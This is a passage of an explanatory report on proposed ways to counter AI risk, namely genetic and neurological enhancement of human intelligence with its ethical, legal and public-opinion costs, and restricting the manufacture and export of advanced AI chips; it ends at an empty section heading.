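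The main missing step, as EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* notes, is making human sperm and eggs from stem cells. In 2016 a Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi made mouse eggs from stem cells, some of which had been made from tail cells, and fertilised them, though only a few per cent of the embryos became pups. Human cells have been harder to work with. Mitinori Saitou's group in Kyoto reported in 2024 that it could grow large numbers of the precursors of human eggs and sperm, but those cells had not gone through meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes.

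In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different way of making eggs. They replaced the nuclei of donated human eggs with nuclei from skin cells, then made the eggs discard half of their chromosomes. Of the 82 eggs they fertilised, about 9% developed for around six days, long enough for a clinic to consider transferring an embryo, but all had abnormal chromosomes. The technique uses up one donated egg for every egg it makes, so although it might eventually help an infertile woman have a child, it couldn't supply the hundreds of eggs that stronger selection needs.

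No baby has been born from a human egg or sperm grown from stem cells in a laboratory. Forecasts have also slipped. In 2016 and 2017, when Branwen made his estimates, researchers talked about making human eggs from other cells within five or ten years. In 2025 Hayashi estimated about seven. Even after the first success, doctors will want to know that the children are healthy before anyone puts embryos through ten rounds of the process. The reading list for If Anyone Builds It includes a proposed shortcut, iterated meiotic selection, which would repeat meiosis in cultured cells without making an embryo each time. It would still require the hardest step, controlling human meiosis in the laboratory.

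### Rewriting the genome

Selection is limited to variants that the parents already carry. Germline editing would change the DNA directly, in an embryo or in the cells that give rise to one, and could in principle add variants that neither parent has. It would also work with a single embryo.

*Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), the paper that proponents cite most often, is about disease. In it, Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell, Loïc Yengo and colleagues modelled the effects of editing embryos at the sites that affect common illnesses. They found that changing around ten variants per disease could cut the lifetime risk of some diseases more than tenfold, and cited a prediction that such editing would become feasible within three decades. *If Anyone Builds It* lists the paper among its resources on enhancing intelligence, with a note that it deals with diseases.

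Geneticists often assume that liability to a disease follows a bell curve and that people become ill when their liability passes a threshold. If a disease affects 5% of people, editing that lowers a person's liability by one standard deviation cuts their risk more than tenfold, to about 0.4%. Intelligence has no such threshold, and a shift of one standard deviation is 15 IQ points. Some diseases also have a few genetic variants with large effects, such as the version of the *APOE* gene that greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Researchers have found no common variants with similarly large effects on intelligence.

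A rough calculation suggests how many genetic edits it might take to raise IQ. Suppose that half the variance in IQ comes from 10,000 variants with equal effects, each with two equally common versions. IQ has a variance of 15², or 225, so each variant would account for 112.5/10,000, or about 0.011. Swapping one copy for the better version would then raise IQ by about 0.15 points, and a gain of 15 points would take about 100 correct changes. Real variants differ in their effects, so an editor who knew which had the largest effects could make fewer changes. The same arithmetic gives an absurd gain of 1,500 points from correcting every unfavourable copy, so the additive model must fail before that point.

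Editing would also require knowing which variants cause higher intelligence, because changing a marker that has no effect achieves nothing. Selection doesn't require this, since it also works with markers that merely tend to be inherited with a cause. If only half of the chosen variants were real causes, a gain of 15 points would take 200 edits instead of 100, with twice as many chances to damage something else.

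Laboratories are a long way from safely making a hundred edits to the DNA of a human embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, was trying to disable a single gene to protect them from HIV. Three such children are known. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University found that when the editing tool CRISPR cut a chromosome in a human embryo, the embryo often lost part or all of that chromosome. Newer tools can change one letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which should be safer, but nobody has shown that they can make that many changes in a human embryo without serious errors.

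Gene editing has gone further in animals. The company eGenesis has produced pigs with 69 edits, to make their organs more suitable for transplants into people, and a living patient received a kidney from one of them in 2024. The company edited cells in a dish rather than embryos, picked out the cells in which the edits had worked and cloned pigs from them. The same approach could produce a heavily edited human, since a laboratory could keep editing and checking a line of cells for as long as it liked. A 2025 article by Denecke and Korpan explores repeated editing of this kind. But somebody would then have to clone a human being or turn the edited cells into eggs or sperm, and the second option runs into the same obstacle as iterated embryo selection.

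Cloning could in theory raise intelligence without any knowledge of which variants matter. A clone of an extraordinarily able person would have the same genes but not the same upbringing or luck, and would probably be somewhat less exceptional. Branwen estimates that the clone would be three or four standard deviations above average, or 45 to 60 IQ points. Chinese scientists cloned macaques in 2018, after many failed attempts, but there is no confirmed human clone, and many countries forbid the practice. Branwen also considers building whole genomes from chemicals, which would allow any set of variants and which he estimated would cost around $1 billion per genome. Scientists have built bacterial genomes this way and have assembled a synthetic version of the yeast genome chromosome by chromosome, but the human genome is more than 200 times as long as that of yeast.

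### Changing the brains of adults

Any method that worked on living researchers would save two decades. Benson-Tilsen has also looked at these methods, and in *New cause area* he says he thinks most ways of amplifying intelligence are unpromising, apart from genetic choices for future children. The experiments so far mostly support his view.

Stimulant drugs have small effects in healthy adults. In meta-analyses from 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance on cognitive tests by about 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by about 0.21. On an IQ scale that would be 2 or 3 points, for as long as the drug lasted. They found no clear benefit from amphetamine. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) used a task somewhat more like research. They gave 40 volunteers a drug or a placebo and asked them to choose the most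 valuable set of items that would fit in a bag, a problem with so many combinations that people need a good strategy. On the drugs, people tried harder and took longer, but their solutions were no better and the quality of their effort fell.

Mild electrical stimulation through the scalp has a similar record. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Some later studies have reported better memory in older adults after several sessions, but none has shown a lasting rise in general intelligence.

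Preventing harm to the brain works better than adding something to a healthy one. Lead and iodine deficiency both lower children's intelligence, and a commenter on *New cause area* claimed that campaigns against lead gain an IQ point for less than a dollar. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be excellent but that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated. Such measures bring many children closer to their potential, and some of those children may become outstanding researchers. They wouldn't raise anybody above the present human range, and they take as long to affect research as genetic methods do.

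Gene editing in adults is much more speculative. In a 2023 article, Denecke and Korpan argued that adults might be able to raise their intelligence significantly by editing their brain cells. The treatment would have to reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons and make hundreds of changes in each, without setting off a dangerous immune reaction. So far, researchers have changed single genes. In 2025, for example, scientists at the Broad Institute used a virus to deliver a gene editor to the brains of mice with a fatal prion disease, which has one known target. The mice lived about 50% longer. Even a perfect delivery system might do little for intelligence, because many of the relevant variants affect how the brain develops before birth and in childhood. Nobody knows how much effect editing them in an adult would have.

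Brain-computer interfaces have achieved more in people than any of these methods, but they have been used to restore lost abilities, not to make thinking faster or better. People with paralysis have used implanted electrodes to move a cursor or produce speech. In 2023 a Stanford group turned one woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that healthy people can already exchange information with a computer through their eyes and fingers, so a direct link would gain them little unless their brains could use the extra information.

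One small line of work does aim to improve a mental ability. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They then stimulated it with patterns recorded when each patient had remembered something correctly, and performance on memory tasks improved by about 35%. The study had few patients, many of whom already had poor memories, so it is weak evidence of what an implant could do for a healthy scientist. Benson-Tilsen's own article on how interfaces might improve problem-solving is listed as speculation on If Anyone Builds It's reading list.

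### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is another name for the mind uploading that Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed. Under most proposals, researchers would preserve and slice a brain, image every slice, trace the connections between neurons, work out how each connection behaves and then simulate the whole brain. An emulation of an adult would not need to grow up, and a laboratory could run thousands of copies of one researcher.

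Scientists can do the first few of these for very small brains. They mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm can do. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simplified computer model and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. This is progress, but it is far from reproducing everything a fly does.

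Scanning a whole human brain would produce a daunting amount of data. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole brain is around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the same method would produce about 1.7 million petabytes. Images of the wiring also show only roughly how strong each connection is, and even less about how connections change as a person learns. An emulated scientist couldn't do new work without such changes. No published work gives a reliable date for solving these problems.

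### When an enhanced person could start work

In a comment on *New cause area*, one reader allowed 20 to 25 years from birth to active research. By that estimate, the earliest a child born in 2027 using genetic methods would be doing research is 2047 to 2052. Methods that need lab-grown eggs can't start until those eggs work, and careful doctors might then want to follow the first children for years before going further. Benson-Tilsen also expects a long wait, and writes about reducing it from 50 years to 40.

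The waiting times in the table below start from the end of 2026. Those for lab-grown eggs assume Hayashi's estimate is right and allow no time for safety trials, so they are minimums.

| Method | Claimed or calculated gain | Evidence | Years until an enhanced person or mind could do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, 5 to 10 embryos | 3 to 7 IQ points before losses in the clinic | Simulations and comparisons of adult siblings; no selected child has yet grown up | 21 to 26 |
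| Selection among hundreds of lab-grown eggs | About 14 points from 500 embryos | Pups from lab-grown mouse eggs; no human births | At least 27 |
| Iterated embryo selection | Up to 65 points after five rounds and 130 after ten, according to Shulman and Bostrom | No demonstration in humans; needs human sperm and eggs from stem cells | At least 30 |
| Editing at many sites | About 15 points per 100 correct changes, in an idealised model | Three children with edits to one gene; pigs with 69 edits | Up to about 55, if editing becomes feasible within three decades |
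| Drugs and brain stimulation | Equivalent to 0 to 3 points, temporarily | Many human trials | None, but the gain is too small to matter much |
| Gene editing in adult brains | Large, according to proponents | Changes to single genes in mice | Unknown |
| Brain-computer interfaces | No measured gain in reasoning | Speech and cursor control for people with paralysis; better memory in a few patients | Unknown |
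| Whole brain emulation | Much faster thinking and many copies | A wiring map of a fly's brain and of one cubic millimetre of human cortex | Unknown, probably decades |

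## What are the ethical and social costs of enhancement?

Any method that could add more than a few IQ points would act on children before birth, so most of the risk would fall on people who had no say. Benson-Tilsen favours enhancement, but his *Downside risks of genomic selection*, published under his online name (tsvibt, 2022), lists many things that could go wrong. He warns that some of them are unlikely or fixable.

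### Medical harm

Choosing among embryos is the safest genetic method, because the parents could have conceived any of those children naturally. The mother still has to take hormones and have a minor operation to collect her eggs, and a fertile couple would be doing this to raise their child's IQ by a few points.

Editing can also damage DNA, as it did when embryos at Columbia lost whole chromosomes. Even a perfect edit can have unwanted effects, because many genes do several jobs (pleiotropy). ACSH's *Designer DNA* points out that nobody knows everything that most genes do. The gene that He Jiankui targeted, *CCR5*, helps HIV enter cells. People without a working copy resist most strains of HIV, but West Nile virus is more likely to make them seriously ill. tsvibt gives the example of the sickle-cell variant, which causes a severe disease in people with two copies but protects people with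 one copy against malaria. A genetic study in a country without malaria would find only the harm.

Variants that raise intelligence might also have hidden downsides. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that many of them make people less sociable or more prone to mental illness. Benson-Tilsen replied that higher IQ tends to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric conditions. The main exception that he knew of was autism, which had a correlation of about 0.2 with IQ.

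Even a weak genetic correlation between IQ and autism matters more as enhancement gets stronger. Suppose that 2% of children are autistic, that autism and IQ are equally heritable, and that autism follows the threshold model geneticists use for disease. If the genetic correlation is 0.2, a gain of 5 IQ points would raise the share of autistic children to about 2.3%, while a gain of 50 points would raise it to about 8%. Parents could also select against autism, though this would reduce the gain in IQ. Some parents wouldn't regard autism as a harm.

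The calculation assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the normal range, and they may not. tsvibt argues that a body might cope with any 50 variants for height but fail with a thousand of them together, and gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, who grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. The comparison is imperfect because a hormonal disorder caused Wadlow's height. A brain far outside the normal range might similarly outgrow its blood supply or its skull. Polygenic scores might not predict such problems, because they are based on data from people who survived long enough to join a study.

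Editing mistakes can be inherited. Someone with an edit on one copy of a chromosome passes it to half of her children on average, and a defect that appears only in middle age could reach her grandchildren before anyone noticed it. Defenders of editing reply that natural reproduction isn't safe either, since every child has about 60 or 70 mutations that neither parent carried. This is a good answer to anyone who demands zero risk, but a weaker defense of making a hundred deliberate changes, because most random mutations land in DNA that does very little, while an editor would choose sites that affect the brain.

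### Consent, and children with a purpose

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought children might find it harder to see their lives as their own if somebody else had chosen their genes. Nobody consents to their own genes, and parents already make decisions that shape a child's whole life, but he thought genetic design was different because children can argue with their upbringing and eventually reject it, which they can't do with a genome.

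His argument works better against editing than against selection. An edited child can complain that the choice made her worse off, because the same embryo could have developed without the edits. A child born from a selected embryo has no such complaint, since choosing another embryo would have produced a different child.

Benson-Tilsen's answer relies on what the children say once they have grown up. In *The principle of genomic liberty*, he proposes that parents should have a legal right to choose their children's genomes. He would let governments forbid choices that are clearly very unsafe, or that would leave children permanently unable to communicate how they feel. If many adults said they wished they lacked a trait their parents had chosen, later parents, doctors and perhaps lawmakers could respond. This would protect later children but not the first ones. Each generation would also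 need about 20 years to grow up and give its views, and people who want enhanced researchers in time to affect AI have a reason not to wait.

A related objection is that it wrongs children to create them as a means of solving a problem. tsvibt worries about "conscription", in which governments, movements or parents push gifted children into a mission, and about parents who come to value the chosen traits more than the child. But people have always had children for mixed reasons, such as help on the farm, and British law lets parents select an embryo whose tissue matches a sick sibling's. Most people accept this if the parents also love the child for her own sake, and Kant's rule only forbids treating a person *merely* as a means. An enhanced child who is free to ignore AI and choose her own career has much less to complain of than one whose parents and school have planned it for her.

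Benson-Tilsen tries to protect that freedom with a "motivational firewall". He says openly that he works on enhancement because of AI risk, but he wants the programme to offer parents ways to benefit their children, and to be worth having even if AI were harmless. The firewall would restrain institutions better than families, because parents who had read the argument about AI would have hopes for what their daughter would do, and she would probably find out about them.

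### Who could afford it

Several American companies already sell embryo scores. Herasight scores embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as health risks (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Its competitor Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*).

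Prices for embryo screening vary widely and change often. In 2025 Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo, Nucleus launched its service at about $6,000, and Herasight charged up to $50,000. A November 2026 podcast episode about Herasight is titled *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026). In April 2026 GenEmbryomics and Genomic Prediction (2026) announced they would sequence an embryo's whole genome for less than $500, but the test didn't yet include polygenic scores. Parents also have to pay for IVF, which often costs $15,000 to $25,000 per cycle in the United States. For a fertile couple, who wouldn't otherwise need IVF, that could easily be most of the bill.

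Buyers may also misunderstand what they are getting. Nucleus claims to detect differences of 14 IQ points among a couple's embryos (Komando, 2026, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*). That is roughly the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos ranked by the most accurate published score. Choosing the best embryo instead of a random one would add only about half as many points.

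Rich families in rich countries would therefore benefit first, and people of European ancestry would benefit most, because the scores work best for them. Marcy Darnovsky (2021), a prominent critic of heritable editing, argues that it could increase inequality even if it didn't work, because teachers and tutors would treat expensively edited children as special and everyone would credit the genes for the results. But according to an essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, basic embryo selection should be a right, like basic health care, and European countries could pay for it through their public health systems. Benson-Tilsen also wants general access. He expects lab-grown eggs to make the technology cheaper than IVF is now, and he points out that it could reduce inequality if used by couples whose children would otherwise have an average IQ of 85.

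Open access to enhancement gives up control over who is enhanced and what they work on. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen rejects giving enhancement only to morally good people because he thinks this would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught. He concedes that open access is harder to defend as a way to reduce AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead select the people to enhance. This might produce safer researchers, but someone would have to decide who should be enhanced.

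The downside of openness is easy to underestimate. Selection in every American IVF cycle might produce about 250 extra children a year with IQs above 145. Even if one in a hundred of them chose to work on alignment, which is probably generous, that would be only two or three people a year, and others among the 250 would be free to build AI.

### Eugenics and pressure on parents

Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, said its first aim was "to check the birth-rate of the Unfit" (quoted in *What is eugenics?* (2026)). Governments acted on that aim. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, with the Supreme Court's approval from 1927. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and then murdered disabled people in large numbers. Socialists, conservatives, scientists, judges and Protestant clergy were among the idea's supporters, and it persisted after the Nazis fell. According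 to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, involuntary sterilisation was common in many states until at least the 1970s.

Those programmes set out to change a population by deciding who could have children. Defenders of enhancement say that parents choosing for their own child is different. Benson-Tilsen agrees, but doesn't think the absence of force is enough. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* he imagines a government that pays only light-skinned people to have children, which would be wrong even though it forces nobody. He traces the abuses to the belief that some traits are good and others bad for everyone. He wants parents to decide for themselves, with the help of unbiased genetic counselling, privacy rules and laws against genetic discrimination.

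The companies are already advertising something closer to a single standard. Nucleus, whose slogan is "Have your best baby", scores each embryo on IQ. *The New Eugenics* (Hildebrand, 2025) asks whether eugenics has simply been rebranded, with start-ups selling "freedom" where states once ordered sterilisation. This overstates the likeness, since couples can ignore an advertisement. But many private choices can change a population without any order from the state. Denmark offers all pregnant women screening for Down's syndrome, and nearly all who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy, though no law requires it. If embryo selection became that common, parents who refused it might look negligent, and their children might blame them.

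A commenter on *New cause area* worried that Benson-Tilsen won't control how societies use the technology. People who see another group as genetically inferior have often persecuted it, and an enhanced nation might treat its neighbours that way. Benson-Tilsen answered that enhanced children would vary so much that nobody could clearly separate them from other children. That is true of small gains. A randomly chosen enhanced child would outscore a randomly chosen unenhanced one about 59% of the time after a gain of 5 points, but 99% of the time after a gain of 50.

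He also hopes that liberal democracies will develop the technology first and set an example. He says dictators could already force their subjects to use IVF and embryo testing, but as far as he knows they don't. He admits that stronger methods would give them more reason to use force.

Arguing for enhancement as a way to reduce AI risk makes these problems more dangerous. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* warns that a large benefit to society tends to make coercing individuals seem acceptable, and preventing human extinction is as large a benefit as any eugenicist has claimed. A government that believed enhanced researchers were humanity's best hope would be tempted to subsidize the enhancement of children, then to expect parents to choose it, and then to tell the children what to study.

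### The disability-rights objection

Critics such as the bioethicist Adrienne Asch argued that parents who reject an embryo because of one trait let that trait stand for the whole person, and that people with the trait hear that others would prefer they did not exist. The number of people with the trait may also fall, which could weaken political support for the schools and services they rely on.

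The common reply is that wanting to avoid a disability implies nothing about the worth of disabled people. Women take folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida, and few people think this insults those who have it. This reply addresses the concern about the message better than the concern about falling numbers. It is also less convincing for intelligence, which people already use to rank one another. A society that spent billions on raising IQ might well think less of people with intellectual disabilities, whatever individual parents intended. Ordinary vocabulary can add to the problem. The US National Academies note that even "mutation", a common term for a DNA variant, has taken on a negative connotation.

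Benson-Tilsen would protect minorities by giving parents a strong right to pass on their own traits. Under *The principle of genomic liberty*, deaf parents could choose to have a deaf child, and autistic parents could choose to have an autistic child. British law, by contrast, forbids clinics from preferring an embryo with a known serious disability over one without it.

### What the law allows

Most governments restrict editing much more than selection. The Center for Genetics and Society (2020), which campaigns against heritable editing, counted more than 50 countries that had banned it.

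| Jurisdiction | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Choosing an embryo by predicted intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Blocked, because the regulator may not consider applications | Legal |
| United Kingdom | Illegal | Illegal for licensed clinics |
| China | A crime, with up to seven years in prison | Not permitted; embryo testing is for medical reasons only |
| Council of Europe | Forbidden by a convention that about 30 of the 46 members have ratified | Left mainly to national law |

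In the United States, a clinic would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration for editing, and since December 2015 Congress has barred the agency from considering any application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. Congress has to renew the bar each year, and had done so every year through 2025. The bar is a stronger constraint than the lack of federal money, which ACSH says is the only effective one.

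British rules on selection are easier to get around. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that some patients had used data-protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data, which they sent to Herasight in the United States for scoring. China tightened its criminal law in 2021, after a court jailed He Jiankui for three years for practising medicine illegally. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 doesn't bind Britain or Germany, which never signed it.

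Many scientists want a firmer international halt to heritable editing. In 2019 eighteen researchers and ethicists called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium, perhaps for five years. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for developing CRISPR, wrote that the technology was at too early a stage to use in human eggs, sperm or embryos. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene- and cell-therapy researchers and companies proposed a ten-year moratorium. If countries kept to it, no edited child could start work as a researcher before the mid-2050s. Neither moratorium would stop parents from choosing among unedited embryos.

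### What the public thinks

Polls consistently find much more support for preventing disease than for raising intelligence. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 2,537 American adults whether changing a baby's genetic characteristics was an appropriate use of medical technology or took it too far. Of them, 72% called it appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 60% for reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life, and only 19% for making the baby more intelligent. When Pew put similar questions to people in 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 14% considered it appropriate for raising intelligence, although in India 64% did.

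People object less to choosing embryos than to editing them. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,823 Americans and found that 38% would probably screen embryos to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college, and 28% would probably edit them, if the service were free and safe and they were already using IVF. For comparison, 68% would use a course to prepare for the college entrance test. Rémy Furrer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,435 American adults about polygenic screening and found that 77% approved of it for physical health conditions and 36% for behavioural traits, including intelligence.

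In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that about 30% of people favour using such technology to raise intelligence. That is well above Pew's American figure for editing and a little below the results for screening. Disapproval may not limit the practice for long, because the disease tests that most people support produce the same genetic data that a company needs to predict IQ.

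## Can the manufacture of AI chips be limited?

Governments could limit chip production long before any enhanced child grew up. Dozens of specialised companies contribute to an advanced AI chip, and only one, two or three companies in the world can do some of the steps. Restricting one of those companies would reduce supply everywhere. Data centres would still have the millions of chips already installed, so limiting manufacture could slow AI but couldn't stop it by itself.

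### From silicon to data centre

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan and Siltronic in Germany all make wafers, and each could replace part of another's output. Several companies, most of them Japanese, make photoresist, the light-sensitive coating applied to the wafer. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI, lists wafers and photoresist among the places where governments could intervene. Mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon, but chip production continued when a hurricane closed the mines for some weeks in 2024.

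Lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, is much harder to replace. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine produces by hitting about 50,000 drops of molten tin a second with a laser. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it gets their mirrors from the German company Zeiss, probably the only company that can make them. ASML spent 17 years and $9 billion on the technology, according to the columnist Yglesias's *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (2022). Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips.

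Powerful AI doesn't require EUV, however. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 chips with older lithography, and PauseAI says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of them. Without EUV, AI chips would be slower and more expensive, but developers could still train a model like GPT-4.

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind and could eventually fill part of the gap if TSMC closed. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with an older type of machine, which is slower and more expensive.

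An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. More than 20 major companies made computer memory in the 1990s, but repeated slumps ruined most of them. A packaging plant then joins the memory to the processor, and the finished chip goes to a data centre. A shortage of packaging capacity slowed AI chip production in 2023, but TSMC has since greatly expanded its capacity, which shows that a bottleneck can ease within a few years if demand is high enough.

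### Four proposals, from mild to drastic

| Proposal | What it would close | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware progress | Subsidies for chip research, and perhaps the building of better fabs | Existing fabs, making chips much like today's |
| Ban faster parallel processors | Production of AI and graphics chips above a speed limit | Ordinary processors, slower graphics chips and every chip already sold |
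| Moratorium on new data centres | Construction of new sites | Chip factories and existing data centres, including upgrades |
| Dismantle the AI chip supply chain | The most advanced fabs, the makers of their machines, and AI chips themselves | Older technology, for everyday computers and phones |

Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* considers how governments might slow improvements in chips by withdrawing research subsidies, regulating chip factories or imposing penalties. He wrote it with brain emulation in mind, and says he isn't arguing that a delay would be good. He expected slower hardware to hold back emulation more than AGI designed from scratch, which might need only clever software. Given how many chips AI now needs, the same measures would delay both.

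A ban on faster parallel processors would go further. These chips apply one instruction to many numbers at once, which suits AI, video games and cryptocurrency mining. Supporters of a ban compare the chips with enriched uranium. The physics of a simple atomic bomb is well known, but few countries can make enriched uranium, so inspectors concentrate on the material.

Such a speed limit would be hard to write well. After the United States restricted exports to China in 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections between chips that put it just below the limit. Developers can also make up for slower chips by linking more of them. One Huawei system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, as Epoch AI notes. This takes more money and electricity, so a speed limit would still slow AI down, but the richest developers could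 avoid much of the effect by buying more chips.

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new data centres, and many people who live near proposed sites oppose them. Inspectors could easily enforce a moratorium, since large data centres are hard to hide. But companies could put better chips in the buildings they already have. Nvidia claims its newest chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so refitting a site could multiply its computing power without any construction. If only one country stopped building data centres, many of the chips would go abroad.

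David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, proposed the most drastic version in April 2026. He would close the factories that make the most advanced AI chips and get rid of the chips. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed over unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also monitor specialists who could restart production elsewhere. Krueger sees this as a way to avoid both uncontrolled AI and mass surveillance. He argues that if chips keep improving and spreading, governments will eventually have to monitor everyone's computers.

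He thinks consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. But his outline doesn't specify which TSMC factories would close. This matters a great deal because the company makes phone and AI chips in the same factories.

### What export controls on China have done

The closest real test is the American-led effort to deny China advanced chips. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips and tools for making them.

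Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total computing power would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei.

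The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, gives a lower estimate for Huawei. It estimates that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s in 2026 and that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2% as much. Feith (2026) quoted those figures to the US Senate in *AI and the American Dream* as evidence for tighter controls.

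Most people who supply such numbers have a stake in chip policy. David Feith worked on China policy in both Trump administrations, and he and IFP both favour controls. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, as ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* recounts, but Nvidia wants to sell chips there. Epoch AI sells no chips and shows how it built its estimate from each source of memory, but both it and CNAS have received money from Coefficient Giving, a funder concerned about AI risk. The most convincing evidence may be the admission by Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, that Huawei outsells Nvidia in China but can't make enough chips to meet demand even there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

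The controls have probably set China's hardware back by years. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three or four years behind until at least 2030 and says HBM is the main obstacle for now. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The think tank ITIF (2025), which opposes sweeping bans on chip sales, still calls chipmaking equipment such as EUV machines a significant near-term chokepoint.

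Export controls have not kept foreign chips out of China. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's computing power. Huawei built many of its own chips in 2025 from stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts. The American government also loosened the controls in January 2026, when it began to allow sales of the H200, a somewhat older Nvidia chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that up to a million might go to China. Hardly any did, partly because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and shipments had stopped by the end of November.

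Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, a gap American officials had known about for years. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), issued a rule to close it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if a foreign data centre gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

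China therefore has far more computing power than its factories could supply. In October, IFP estimated the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including about a million rented abroad, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported. IFP also estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training AI, yet the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

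Chinese developers have a sixteenfold disadvantage in hardware but are only six months behind American ones. This seems to weaken the case for any plan to slow AI by limiting chips. A major reason for the small gap, according to IFP, is that Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones. A worldwide limit would also slow the leading developers, so there would be fewer new results to copy. It would still have to cut chip supply by a large amount to delay AI by years rather than months.

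Critics say the controls have also created a stronger rival. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a "whole-of-nation effort" to do without Western chip technology, and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Hackers aligned with the Chinese state also attacked Taiwanese chipmakers in 2025 to steal designs, according to *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) from FDD, a hawkish think tank.

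Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without any comparable controls, so it would have wanted its own chips anyway. He is probably right about that, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The chipmakers' sales grew faster than their ability to make advanced chips. That difference matters for a global limit, because it would put the same pressure on every country left outside it.

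Export controls also differ from a production limit in that they affect who gets the chips without reducing how many TSMC makes. In March 2026, while H200 sales to China were stalled, Nvidia switched some of its TSMC capacity to newer chips for American companies. So the controls show how hard it is for a large country to replace ASML and the memory makers, but nobody has yet tried to make the whole industry produce less.

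### How slowly supply can grow

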